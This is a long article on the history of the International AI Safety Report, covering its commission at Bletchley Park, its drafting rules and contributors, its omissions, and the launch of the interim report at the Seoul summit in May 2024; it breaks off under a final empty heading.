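# The International AI Safety Report and its launches before the Seoul and Paris summits

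## How the Bletchley Park summit commissioned a scientific report

The International AI Safety Report surveys published research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers what such AI can do, what risks it poses and which techniques reduce them. The UK government commissioned the report in November 2023, at the first international summit on AI safety. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project. An interim version with 75 contributors, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out on 17 May 2024. The first full version, the *International AI Safety Report*, had 96 contributors and came out on 29 January 2025.

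The interim report came out four days before the Seoul summit, and the full report came out twelve days before the Paris summit. Governments had agreed on this timing before the writing began, and it affected how widely people noticed the report and how much the writers could include.

The UK held the first meeting in the series, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea and the UK co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026.

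### From a speech to a commission

The idea came from Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister. In a speech at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, a week before the summit, he proposed a global panel of experts, nominated by the countries and organisations attending, that would publish a "State of AI Science report" (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He modelled the panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses published climate research for governments. MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, explains that the IPCC does no research of its own and prescribes no policy. But its member governments negotiate the summary of each report line by line.

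About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society came to Bletchley Park. On the first day the governments issued the Bletchley Declaration, published as the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), in which they undertook to build "a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks of the most advanced AI. The report was the first concrete product of that promise. On the second day the countries present agreed to support it, and the UK, as host, announced the terms in a one-page statement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023).

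Under the terms of the commission, Bengio would chair the report, a group of leading AI academics would support him, a panel of country representatives would advise, and the UK would supply the secretariat. The report would summarise existing research and identify priorities for further research, without producing new material. It would make no policy or regulatory recommendations, a condition set from the start rather than a result of limited writing time.

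The plan had changed since Sunak's speech, in which he had said the panel of government nominees would publish the report. Under the statement of 2 November, the nominees advise, and a chair with his own team of academics does the work. In his closing remarks that day, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) still described the earlier plan and told the audience that the whole international community had agreed to it. The revised plan lasted, and it took control of the text away from the nominees.

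Bengio, a Turing Award winner, was a natural choice scientifically. The UK also cited his seat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, which may have helped reassure countries wary of a British project. The UK alone commissioned the report, but the summit's closing press release (UK government, 2023) presented his appointment as something the countries had agreed on together.

### A deadline without a date

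The statement's only sentence on timing was "The Report will be published ahead of the next AI Safety Summit." According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), South Korea had agreed to co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months, and France would hold the next in-person summit a year after Bletchley Park. Taken literally, this meant the report was due by about May 2024, but anyone who regarded the small online meeting as a stopgap would have expected it around November 2024, after twelve months of work instead of six.

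On 1 February 2024, the UK government announced in a press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, that initial findings would be published before the Korean summit in the spring and a second publication would coincide with the French summit. The November 2023 statement had mentioned one report and no interim version. The organisers probably added the interim report because the two summits fell within about a year and they wanted a publication for each.

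The press release also renamed the project, which has had several names. Sunak's "State of AI Science report" had become the "State of the Science" Report at Bletchley. On 1 February it became the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety, and by May the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. The full report of January 2025 is titled International AI Safety Report, with the May title as its subtitle. The second edition adds its year, as in the headline of a CADE news item, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

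### The rules of February 2024

Alongside the press release, the UK government published the project's rules in 33 numbered paragraphs, titled *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety: principles and procedures* (2024). Some rules concern the schedule and others the writers' freedom, and the two are in tension.

Paragraph 12 scheduled the first publication for the second quarter of 2024 and another, building on it, for the fourth quarter. The later one slipped to January 2025. Under paragraph 13, the secretariat was to explore options for reports beyond 2024, aiming to announce a plan before the second publication. Paragraphs 14 and 15 limited the procedures to these two publications and required a review before any more.

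The secretariat, or support staff, had to ensure that the report was "delivered to a high quality and on time". The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that became the AI Security Institute in 2025, hosted the secretariat. The staff recruited writers on the chair's behalf, convened the panel, collated its comments and coordinated the resulting edits. They also advised the chair on making the text suitable for a policy audience.

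Paragraph 25 called for a review of the panel's membership after each summit. Paragraph 9 allowed high-quality sources that had not been peer reviewed, on the ground that AI was developing quickly. The allowance matters because peer review can take longer than the whole first writing period.

Within these limits, the chair had ultimate responsibility for the report. Under paragraph 17, he had the final decision on its scope, its content and final wording, and the membership of the writing group. He appointed the writing group, made up of researchers who would draft the text, and a separate group of senior advisers to guide them. Contributors would be named in the published report and share the credit.

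The list in paragraph 17 does not include publication dates, so the chair could cut the scope if the work did not fit the time, but he had no authority to postpone. The dates could still move, and the full report came out later than planned. But a chair who does not control the deadline will tend to leave things out when time is short.

The UK government paid for the report's staff and owned the copyright. Its science department gave the report a number in its own research series, and the secretariat sat inside a government institute. But Bengio wrote in his foreword to the interim report that it had been important to him that the UK agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists. Paragraph 17 makes that assurance a rule, which is stronger evidence of independence than the foreword because anyone can check a decision against it. The rule doesn't cover softer kinds of influence, such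 as advice on what suits a policy audience.

### From frontier AI to general-purpose AI

Bengio's control over scope had an early effect. The commission was for a report on "frontier AI", which the Bletchley Declaration had defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, as well as "relevant specific narrow AI" with capabilities that could cause harm. Narrow AI is trained for one task or a few similar ones, such as screening job applications.

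The interim report dropped that second part and covered only general-purpose AI. It distinguished a model, the trained mathematical core, from a system, the product built around it. GPT-4, for example, is a model, and the ChatGPT app is a system. A model is general-purpose if it can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. A system is general-purpose if it runs on such a model or on a specialised model derived from one. The tasks may all lie within one field, so software that handles many different problems in structural biology qualifies. The report concentrated on general-purpose AI at least as capable as the leading models of early 2024. General-purpose AI need not be nearly as capable as artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that would equal or surpass people at nearly all mental work.

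The restriction to general-purpose AI excluded narrow AI, which the interim report acknowledged can lead to biased hiring, car crashes and harmful medical advice. It also excluded military uses such as autonomous weapons, which the report left to other forums. The interim report attributed this focus to the short time for writing, the rapid progress of general-purpose AI and the thinner research on its risks. The full report, which was written over a longer period, kept the restriction and cited only the last two reasons. Time pressure may have prompted the choice in 2024, but it can't explain why the full report kept it.

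### Twenty-eight countries or thirty

Accounts of the project variously mention 28, 29 and 30 countries, and each figure is correct for a different list.

| List | Countries | Other bodies | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | 28 | EU | |
| Statement commissioning the report, 2 November 2023 | 29 | EU | Mexico added |
| Expert Advisory Panel, from February 2024 | 30 | EU, UN | New Zealand and the UN added |
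| Panel for the full report, January 2025 | 30 | EU, UN, OECD | OECD added |

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is made up mostly of richer countries. New Zealand endorsed the Declaration only on 23 October 2024, long after its nominee had joined the panel. Other figures come from the same lists. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the minister who said that "28 governments" had signed left out the EU. Paragraph 23 of the principles and procedures lists 31 nominees, from 30 countries and the EU, plus one from the UN.

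That paragraph does contain a mistake. It describes the nominees as coming from each nation "present" at Bletchley, but New Zealand is on neither of the November lists of countries represented. The wording in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of panel members, "invited to the UK AI Safety Summit", is more accurate. At the summit, 28 countries and the EU backed the Declaration, and 29 countries and the EU backed the report. The panel drew on 30 countries.

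### Advice from nominees and approval by governments

The 30 governments that named panel members do not endorse the text, and this is the biggest difference between the project and its model.

Government delegates to the IPCC approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, over days of negotiation in which governments can ask for different wording. They then accept the longer scientific chapters behind it without line-by-line discussion. Acceptance signifies that the chapters give "a comprehensive, objective and balanced view" (IPCC 2024). This process commits governments to the report. The chapter *Governmental Approval* quotes Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, as saying that because all governments had approved the report, they had "full ownership of its contents".

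Governments choose the members of the AI report's panel, who act as advisers. The panel meets at least twice during the writing of each report and gives feedback on drafts. The secretariat collects the comments and works with the chair to bring the panel to consensus. If they fail, the chair decides. The panel then sees a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees may have a differing view noted in a footnote or an appendix. Governments do not vote on the text, and both the interim and the full report open with a disclaimer that they do not represent the views of the governments that supported them.

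The line between expert and official is less clear in practice. The panel for the interim report included professors and a Sony executive, but also the UK's chief scientific adviser and an official of the US Department of Commerce. Governments can also change their nominees. By July 2025 the United States had replaced its first nominee with a deputy general counsel from the same department, and the seats of Australia and the Philippines were awaiting nominations. A government can thus shape the comments that reach the chair, but it cannot block a sentence. In a short update in November 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, described the panel's role, if anything, more strictly, noting that it had "provided technical feedback only".

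The arrangement avoided line-by-line negotiation among 30 governments, which would have been hard to fit into the spring of 2024. It also means the writers do not have to bargain over wording. But because ministers never agreed to the findings, they can set aside any they dislike without going back on a commitment.

One member, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, used the right to dissent in the interim report. He objected that its general tone was "excessively negative" and could lead policymakers to think the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. An IPCC delegate who objected to the tone could have contested the summary sentence by sentence, but Seoighe's objections appeared on a page headed "Differing views", after the conclusion and the chair's note.

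## Writing the interim report in six months

The UK announced the report on 2 November 2023 and published the interim version 197 days later, on 17 May 2024. An IPCC assessment typically takes five to seven years, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank.

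The day after the commission, Bengio discussed the deadline in an interview with the Canadian news site The Logic. *Bengio backs creation of Canadian AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2023) described the job as a "six-month sprint", so he was evidently already working towards the small Korean summit and not the French one a year off. He expected to call on people well beyond computer science, in fields such as ethics, national security, biosafety and chemical weapons. Countries with large resource industries had reportedly lobbied to weaken the IPCC's conclusions, and Bengio feared similar pressure on his own work, though he thought the tight timeline might limit it.

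That was a forecast made before any work had begun. The reasoning is plausible, because a government that wants different wording needs drafts to object to and time to press its objections, and this schedule allowed few drafts and little time. But a short schedule leaves out useful critics as well as lobbyists, and that caused some of the gaps in the interim report.

### The schedule

On 1 February 2024, Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, and Bengio presented the 32 members of the Expert Advisory Panel during her visit to Montréal. By then 91 of the 197 days had passed. Some of the delay was probably unavoidable, since governments chose the members and the secretariat had to get a name from each one. The UK government announced that the members would "now set to work", with fifteen weeks left.

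In those weeks the panel had to comment on a full draft and then see a near-final version. Between the two readings, the secretariat had to collect comments from up to 32 people and coordinate the edits. In his foreword to the interim report, Bengio thanked the panel for helping to shape the scope at the start and for commenting on the full draft later. If the panel began discussing the scope only in February, the writers can hardly have had a full draft ready for comment before March.

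They may have started some sections earlier. Bengio credited "many experts" with six months of effort, but he thanked the writers and senior advisers for their commitment over "the past few months", which may mean most of them joined after the new year.

Someone was probably still editing the interim report in the last days before publication, after the panel had presumably seen its near-final version. The report's list of example models includes Llama 3, which Meta released on 18 April, and AlphaFold 3, a predictor of molecular structures that Google DeepMind announced on 8 May, nine days before publication. However, copies of the report differ in small ways, so an editor could also have added AlphaFold 3 after the launch. For example, one copy lists Sören Mindermann, a researcher at Bengio's institute Mila, as scientific coordinator, and another lists him as scientific lead.

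### The seventy-five contributors

The 75 experts were 32 panel members, 26 senior advisers, 16 writers and Mindermann. The count excludes Bengio. Most of the 75 commented or advised, while the writing group, led by Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, drafted the report.

The report has 69 pages of main text and more than 850 numbered references, or a little over four pages and more than fifty references per writer. That is a reasonable load for six months, or even three. Reaching agreement was probably harder. The senior advisers included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned that people could lose control of advanced AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Other advisers were economists, engineers and policy specialists.

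The writers also had to decide which sources to trust, because many had not gone through peer review. The introduction lists six criteria for a high-quality source: it should make an original contribution, engage with the existing literature, discuss objections in good faith, describe and criticise its own methods, state its limitations, and have influenced the scientific community. Work only weeks old can hardly have influenced the scientific community, and a company's announcement of its own model would probably not meet several of the criteria. So the writers must have applied the list loosely, at least for the newest systems.

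Bengio described the work warmly but in little detail. In the May 2024 Chair's note, he called the interim report the product of "extremely rapid collaboration" and was satisfied with how the writers had weighed the evidence, "given the short time available". A chair has good reason to praise a report he is launching, so his list of things to do better next time is more informative. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, one of the 16 writers, later co-authored the Carnegie paper, in which Pouget and colleagues called the interim report's balanced overview "no small feat" considering the limited time and resources. They warned that their co-authors did not necessarily agree with every point, so that judgement may not be Ng's own.

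### What the writers left out

According to the May 2024 Chair's note, the project was short of time, so it had to make "difficult procedural decisions" and leave many issues out or cover them only briefly. The note and the introduction give more specific reasons for some of the gaps.

| Missing or thin | Reason given | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Limited time for writing | Time |
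| Global AI divide and the environment | Too little time for the depth they deserve | Time |
| Input from civil society groups | Short time, as a general explanation | Time |
| Wider reading and clearer grading of studies | Short time | Time |
| Input from companies | Conflicts of interest | Choice |
| Benefits of general-purpose AI | Focus on managing risks | Choice |
| Military uses | Other forums cover them | Choice |
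| Policy recommendations | Terms of the commission and the rules of February 2024 | Rule |
| Detailed discussion of open-weight models | None | Unexplained |

Some of these reasons explain more than others.

#### Depth and outside input

The interim report has about three pages each on labour markets and on loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer constrain an AI system that is causing harm. It has about one page each on the environmental effects of AI and on the global AI divide, the concentration of general-purpose AI research and development in a few Western countries and China. The report attributes this concentration partly to unequal access to computing power.

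Bengio wrote that it had been clear from the start that the writers could not treat every issue in depth, and he named the divide and the environment as subjects for fuller treatment. That explains why some sections had to be short, but not why these two were. The writers reported a broad consensus that the AI of the day was not capable enough for loss of control, whereas the divide already existed. Deciding what to cut was a matter of priorities, though the writers may have had a good reason to give loss of control more space, since experts disagreed strongly about it and explaining a disagreement takes room.

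The shortage of outside input is easier to put down to the deadline. Bengio limited contributions to the writers, the senior advisers and experts needed for particular sections, among them "a very limited set" of civil society organisations. The acknowledgements thank five organisations for comments, and all five are British:

- the Ada Lovelace Institute
- the Alan Turing Institute
- the Centre for Long-Term Resilience
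- the Centre for the Governance of AI
- the UK AI Safety Institute, which hosted the secretariat.

This is a narrow group for a project with panel members from 30 countries, and it looks like the result of asking whoever was easiest to reach. Non-profit groups were better represented than this suggests, though, because several writers worked for them, including Deborah Raji of Mozilla and Theodora Skeadas of Humane Intelligence.

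Bengio also wanted the next report to draw on more of the literature, to be more explicit about how convincing each study is given its methods, and to summarise the evidence more concisely. Assessing the studies' methods matters most to policymakers, who can't easily tell a strong study from a weak one when both appear as a number in brackets.

#### One restriction and two explanations

The introduction attributes the exclusion of narrow AI partly to limited time, while Bengio wrote in the May 2024 Chair's note, "I am confident that this was the right decision."

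A decision made under pressure can still be a good one. Bengio promised that the next report, "whatever its scope", would be more precise about which kinds of AI it covered, but he did not commit to keeping the restriction.

The chair had the power to set the scope, and the rules gave him another reason to narrow it that neither text mentions. Under paragraph 4 of the UK government's principles and procedures, reports should aim to be comprehensive about the AI systems within their scope. A short report could not have come close to covering all of AI comprehensively, but it could come closer if it covered only general-purpose AI.

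Pouget and colleagues listed the narrow scope first among four limitations of the process. The report left out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already affect many people. They conceded that a wider scope makes a report slower to write and gives governments more to disagree about. The other three limitations were that the report covered only risks, that only a few dozen countries, mostly high-income, took part under procedures set by the UK alone, and that the report relied only on published sources. They considered compromises like these inevitable in such a new and urgent project.

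That seems right for the scope and much of the evidence, but less convincing for the procedures. Three months passed between the commission and the publication of the rules, and the UK could at least have shown the other governments a draft in that time.

#### Keeping companies out

Bengio wrote that he had intentionally excluded private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest. He could do this only with people he selected himself, and the Japanese government nominated Hiroaki Kitano of Sony to the panel. The contributor list was written with some care about industry ties, and notes that Pascale Fung, one of the senior advisers, contributed before taking a role at Meta.

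Company staff were excluded, but the writers still used company research. They reported, for instance, that Anthropic's Claude 3 approached the performance of graduate-level experts on questions in biology, physics and chemistry, citing Anthropic's own documentation of the model. This was hard to avoid, because companies had built the leading models and often knew most about them. But the writers had to use the companies' public claims without being able to question the people who had made them. They also had no access to unpublished data, a gap that Pouget and colleagues criticised.

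In the same note, Bengio invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence for the next report. He was relaxing the exclusion after a single edition, when the companies' interests had not changed but the team had more time. A team can manage conflicts of interest by asking for written submissions and checking them, but this takes time. So the deadline, and not only conflicts of interest, probably played a part in this choice too. The invitation had some effect, as the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) names civil society and industry contributors from Australia.

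#### Neutrality on policy

The ban on policy recommendations was part of the commission. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website, Bengio wrote that the interim report contained none, "as requested". The report therefore left out a proposal he had made to Hemmadi in the interview of November 2023. He had said that companies should have to show independent scientists, commissioned by governments, that a system is safe before they receive a licence for it.

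The writers left out more than the rule required. Paragraph 11 of the principles and procedures requires neutrality and forbids recommendations, which would still allow a neutral description of what regulators have tried and how well it has worked. The writers chose not to discuss policy interventions for reducing risks, and they also left out how regulation might affect the pace of AI development. They mention a few laws in passing, for example on privacy. Their caution is understandable, since the panel included nominees of the United States, China and the EU, and there were only a few weeks to settle an argument.

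The writers came close to taking a policy position in the conclusion, where they invoked the precautionary principle to argue that it was urgent to build consensus and commit resources to studying and reducing the risks. The principle holds that a serious possible harm can justify action before the evidence is complete. Whether to adopt it is a policy question, and in the introduction the writers had left policymakers to decide how much caution to show when risks remain ambiguous.

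#### The debate over open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The interim report called such models "open-source" and gave Llama 3 as an example. It noted that scientists were still discussing their advantages and disadvantages for reducing risk, but said it would not discuss these in detail and gave no reason.

The obvious guess is that the writers left this out for lack of time, which would fit Bengio's general explanation. But the omission fits poorly with the project's purpose. Under paragraph 8 of the principles and procedures, reports should acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and present the debate objectively. The writers identified a debate among scientists but declined to present it. They may have found it hard to agree on a neutral account in the weeks they had, because the scientific question is so close to the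 policy question of whether to restrict the release of such models.

### Ciarán Seoighe's differing views

The "Differing views" page has two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, then the country's public funder of scientific research.

The first entry is Seoighe's objection to the "excessively negative" tone. He accepted that the text describes the future of AI as open, but thought its bleak language could still weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

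The second entry lists what he wanted from future editions:

- An assessment of how generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, affects the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes. He wanted this from a socio-technical perspective as well as a technical one, meaning that it should also consider the people and institutions around the technology.
- The range of regulatory approaches that could reduce risks to society, alongside the technical solutions.
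- The importance of human rights assessments, which identify how a system could affect people's rights, and their role in reducing risks before anyone develops or deploys it.

The other 31 panel members had no dissent noted, but that doesn't mean they agreed with every sentence. The contributors wrote in the conclusion that they continued to disagree on several questions, "minor and major", and according to the disclaimer at the front, the text doesn't represent the views of any individual, including Bengio. A formal objection from a country's nominee is a rather serious step, and some members may have preferred to raise their points only in the meetings. Under the rules, only panel members could have a dissent noted, not the writers or senior advisers.

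More time probably would not have settled Seoighe's objection to the tone. The writers had already stated in both the executive summary and the conclusion that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, and Seoighe had taken this into account, so another reassuring sentence would not have helped. The negative impression came mostly from the subject matter. The chapter on risks takes up about 27 pages, while the benefits get a few scattered sentences. Hemmadi (2024), in *Bengio's landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks*, observed on the day of publication that the report deliberately concentrates on AI's potential liabilities. Pouget and colleagues also mentioned Seoighe's dissent when they criticized the focus on risks.

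That focus came from the commission. The UK government's *“State of the Science” Report* (2023) statement had asked for a review of research on the "risks and capabilities" of frontier AI and did not mention benefits. The writers could have softened some of the wording with more editing. But Bengio, who had the final say, wrote in the May 2024 Chair's note that a balanced discussion had been especially important to him, so he presumably thought the text was already balanced. The two men seem to have disagreed about what balance requires in a report on risks, and an extra month might not have settled that.

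More time would have helped with the requests in the second entry about effects on society. The interim report had about two pages on disinformation and the manipulation of public opinion but no section on education, and adding one required reading and writing. More time would also have helped with human rights assessments, which would have fitted into the existing section on risk assessment. Regulatory approaches were harder to include because the writers had ruled out discussing policy interventions. Bengio would have had to read the neutrality rule more narrowly, as a ban on recommending policies but not on describing them.

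Seoighe did not leave the project over any of this. Bengio and colleagues list him among the contributors to the full report.

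## The launch before the Seoul summit in May 2024

The UK government published the interim report on Friday, 17 May 2024. The Seoul summit opened the following Tuesday, so delegations had a weekend and one working day to study the text beforehand.

### The presentation on 22 May

On 21 May, Sunak and South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired a video meeting of leaders. On 22 May, Donelan and South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, chaired an in-person meeting of digital ministers at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology in Seoul.

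Two weeks earlier, West (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit set for two days of talks*, had reported that the interim report would guide the discussions on both days. The official programme, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists the report only for the second day, in the first of two ministers' sessions, "action to strengthen AI safety". West reported that this session would run for two hours from 14:20 Korean time. Ministers were to use the report to discuss the risks of current and near-future models and ways to reduce them, and to plan its final version. An hour-long second session covered subjects such as energy, jobs and disinformation.

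Bengio dates the delivery of the report to 22 May. Benjamin Prud'homme, a vice-president at Mila, presented it, according to *Consul General Visits Mila*, a notice from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs about a later visit to the institute. Prud'homme belonged to the secretariat that supported the report's writers and was not one of the writers himself. He almost certainly spoke in the first session. Neither the programme nor the timetable gives the length of his presentation, but it probably lasted only minutes, because ministers also had to present their national AI safety institutes within the same two hours.

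The organisers had expected representatives of all 30 countries on the Expert Advisory Panel. The participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) guidance includes only 20 governments. Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria are missing, so the list has no Latin American government. Eight of these ten adopted the ministers' joint statement that day, so some may have taken part remotely.

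Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Tencent among those at the ministers' sessions. Bengio had kept company representatives out of the writing, but they were present when governments discussed the result. The Japanese account of the safety session covers Nishida's remarks on Japan's new AI safety institute and doesn't mention the report. This is weak evidence about the whole discussion because the account summarizes only one delegation's contribution, but it suggests what that delegation thought worth telling people at home.

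### The press release

The first sentence of the UK government's press release, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, misdescribes the report as "new research supported by over 30 nations" that showed what AI could do if governments and society "fail to deepen their collaboration on AI safety". The report contained no new research, and the countries had nominated advisers but had not endorsed the text. Its writers had not compared a world with more collaboration to one with less. The sentence is an argument for holding a summit, though Bengio used almost the same words about collaboration on his own website.

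Further down, the officials were more careful, acknowledging that experts disagreed about current capabilities and about how likely the extreme risks were. They conveyed what the experts agreed on less well, as a comparison with the executive summary by Bengio and the writers shows.

| Subject | Executive summary of the interim report | Press release |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Some experts think a slowdown is by far most likely, others that extremely rapid progress is possible or likely | Rapid so far, with uncertainty about whether the pace will last |
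| Biological weapons | No strong evidence that current systems pose this risk; future large-scale threats hard to rule out | "AI-enabled terrorism", as an extreme risk on which opinions differ |
| Loss of control | Broad consensus that current systems lack the capabilities; disagreement about future ones | Another extreme risk on which opinions differ |
| Jobs | Many people could lose their jobs, but many economists expect new jobs to offset the losses, possibly completely | "Large-scale unemployment", as an extreme risk on which opinions differ |

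The second and third rows matter most. On biological weapons, the few available studies gave no clear evidence that the AI of early 2024 made it easier for malicious people to obtain pathogens than the internet already did. A minister who read only the press release would have learned that experts were divided on both risks, but not the reassuring half of each finding. The omission may not have been deliberate, since a short release has to leave things out, but it made the report sound more alarming about the AI of the day than it was.

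The release also quotes 13 supporters besides Donelan and Bengio. All 13 had worked on the report, seven as senior advisers, five as panel members and one, Yejin Choi, as a writer. Several praised its balance, including Nuria Oliver, Spain's nominee, and Ziv Katzir, Israel's. Seoighe, who had objected to the tone, isn't quoted. Bronwyn Fox, Australia's nominee, called the report "brave and insightful" and hoped that future editions would give more room to First Nations peoples. None of this is unusual for a government announcement, but readers on 17 May had no outside assessment to compare with the praise.

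### The ministers' forewords

Donelan and Lee each wrote a foreword to the interim report, and each described it in terms of their own country's summit.

Donelan called the report "a key outcome" of the Bletchley Park summit and a testament to the "Bletchley Effect", her name for the power of bringing brilliant people together to work on a great challenge. The credit is partly fair, because the report would not have existed without the summit. But readers learn little about the content from her praise, and most of the people she brought together at Bletchley Park did not write the report. She also stressed the "significant gaps in our current knowledge" and hoped the report would encourage research to close them, which is close to what the writers concluded.

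Lee's foreword is headed "A critical step forward and a Call to Action on AI Safety", although the text could make no recommendations. He first described the benefits of AI in areas such as healthcare and transport, then its risks, from biased algorithms to autonomous systems beyond human control. He hoped that experts would find ways of reducing risk that suit both developed and developing countries, so that "innovation and responsible AI coexist harmoniously".

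South Korea had added those themes to the summit. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), quotes Yoon as telling the opening session that the discussion would now expand to "innovation and inclusivity". The report focused on risks and had little on either theme, with a single page on the global AI divide. So the next host, in welcoming the report, emphasised the subjects it covered least. Neither minister mentioned the findings that there was no strong evidence of the biological risk from current systems and that these systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control.

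### What the Seoul texts say about the report

Governments adopted three texts in Seoul, and the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the wording of all three.

The Seoul Declaration, which the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed on 21 May, does not mention the report. It does mention the companies' safety commitments, the OECD's updated AI principles and a United Nations resolution. The leaders also wrote that they "look forward to the final report" of another group, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI.

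The same leaders did name Bengio's report in an annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. In paragraph 2.2 they affirmed their intention to promote a common scientific understanding through "assessments such as the International AI Safety Report". The purpose was "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". This is the strongest wording in the three texts because it connects the report to policy. But "such as" makes the report one example among others, and "where appropriate" leaves each government free to ignore it.

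The third text is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 22 May, which 27 countries and the EU adopted. In it, the ministers "note the publication of the independent interim" report and "look forward to the final publication" before the French summit. In diplomatic documents, to note something is to acknowledge that it exists without approving of it. By contrast, the leaders "welcome" the OECD principles, and the ministers "commend" the two host governments. The leaders had also used "note" for the companies' commitments.

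The ministers also wrote that the report dealt with the risks of "frontier AI", the term used when the report was commissioned but no longer the report's own. Perhaps an official copied the older description.

Of the 30 countries with a panel member, only Brazil, China and Ireland did not adopt the ministers' statement. China was at the summit, and its nominee, Yi Zeng, had said in the UK government's press release that the report reflected his major suggestions. A government could evidently contribute to the report without adopting the statement, which is an advantage of a report that no government needs to approve.

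The findings may have had little effect on the ministers' wording. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight. Both statements are conditional, so they are consistent with the report. But the ministers also planned thresholds above which such risks would be severe, which the writers had not proposed. Diplomats from 27 countries had probably settled most of the text before 17 May, because they need time to agree.

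The promise about the final version may have been the most important part of the paragraph. Until Seoul, the link to the French summit had been a UK plan. Afterwards, 27 governments and the EU were on record as expecting the report before the leaders met in France.

### Coverage and competition

Hemmadi, writing on the day of publication, called the report "the world's highest-stakes literature review" and found the concerns it listed "well-worn". He reported its estimates that each year's leading models used about four times as much computing power and two and a half times as much data as the previous year's. His article ends with the news, from the same day, that OpenAI was dissolving its superalignment team, which was responsible for the safety of its future models, after the team's two leaders had left.

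By the time the summit opened, the report was no longer the main scientific story. The Star's *World leaders must 'get serious' about AI and its risk* (2024), a wire story in a Malaysian newspaper, begins with a paper in the journal *Science* in which 25 experts argued that governments were moving too slowly. They called for mandatory risk assessments with enforceable consequences and far more money for oversight institutions. The article mentions the interim report only halfway through, describing its experts as uncertain about the future.

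Some of the same people worked on both publications. The Millennium Project's *AI summit in Korea* (2024) lists Bengio and Sören Mindermann, the report's scientific coordinator, among the paper's authors, and describes an online talk that week in which Bengio discussed the paper. Stuart Russell, a senior adviser to the report, supplied a line that newspapers could quote: "There are more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies." The interim report contained nothing as quotable because its rules required neutrality, which makes a text more useful to governments that disagree with each other.

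The UK government's summit page, *AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists the report fifth among its featured items, below four announcements that governments and companies made for the summit. These are the ministers' agreement on severe risks, a network of AI safety institutes, safety commitments by companies from four regions of the world, and a San Francisco office for the UK's own institute. According to Buckley's *Key Outcomes of the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the institute announced the office on 20 May in a progress report. The progress report also listed support for the interim report among the institute's achievements.

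On 22 May, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Samsung and others made a second promise by adopting the Seoul AI Business Pledge at the AI Global Forum, as The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024) reported. The forum ran at the same time and place as the ministers' meeting. In other Korean coverage, Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* led with the country's planned institute, and Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors* took its headline from a passing reference to efficient chips in the ministers' statement. In Britain, Sunak called a general election a few hours after the ministers finished.

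Where journalists and trade groups did cover the report, the press release shaped some of what they wrote. TechRadar's *Another major AI Safety Summit is on the table* described the forthcoming final version as a culmination of research from over 30 countries, confusing the countries that nominated advisers with those the research came from. CSIS thought the summit got a bit less news coverage than the one at Bletchley Park, as one would expect of a "mini summit". Its account of what Seoul had achieved concentrates on the safety institutes and mentions the report only as something the first summit had started.

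The summit gave the report an audience, although the report had many competitors for it. A review of several hundred scientific papers would ordinarily get little attention outside universities, and The Star's readers probably heard of this one only because leaders were about to meet. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, also used the occasion, urging governments in its recommendations to make use of the report and its later editions (Future of Life Institute, 2024).

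### Four days with a long report

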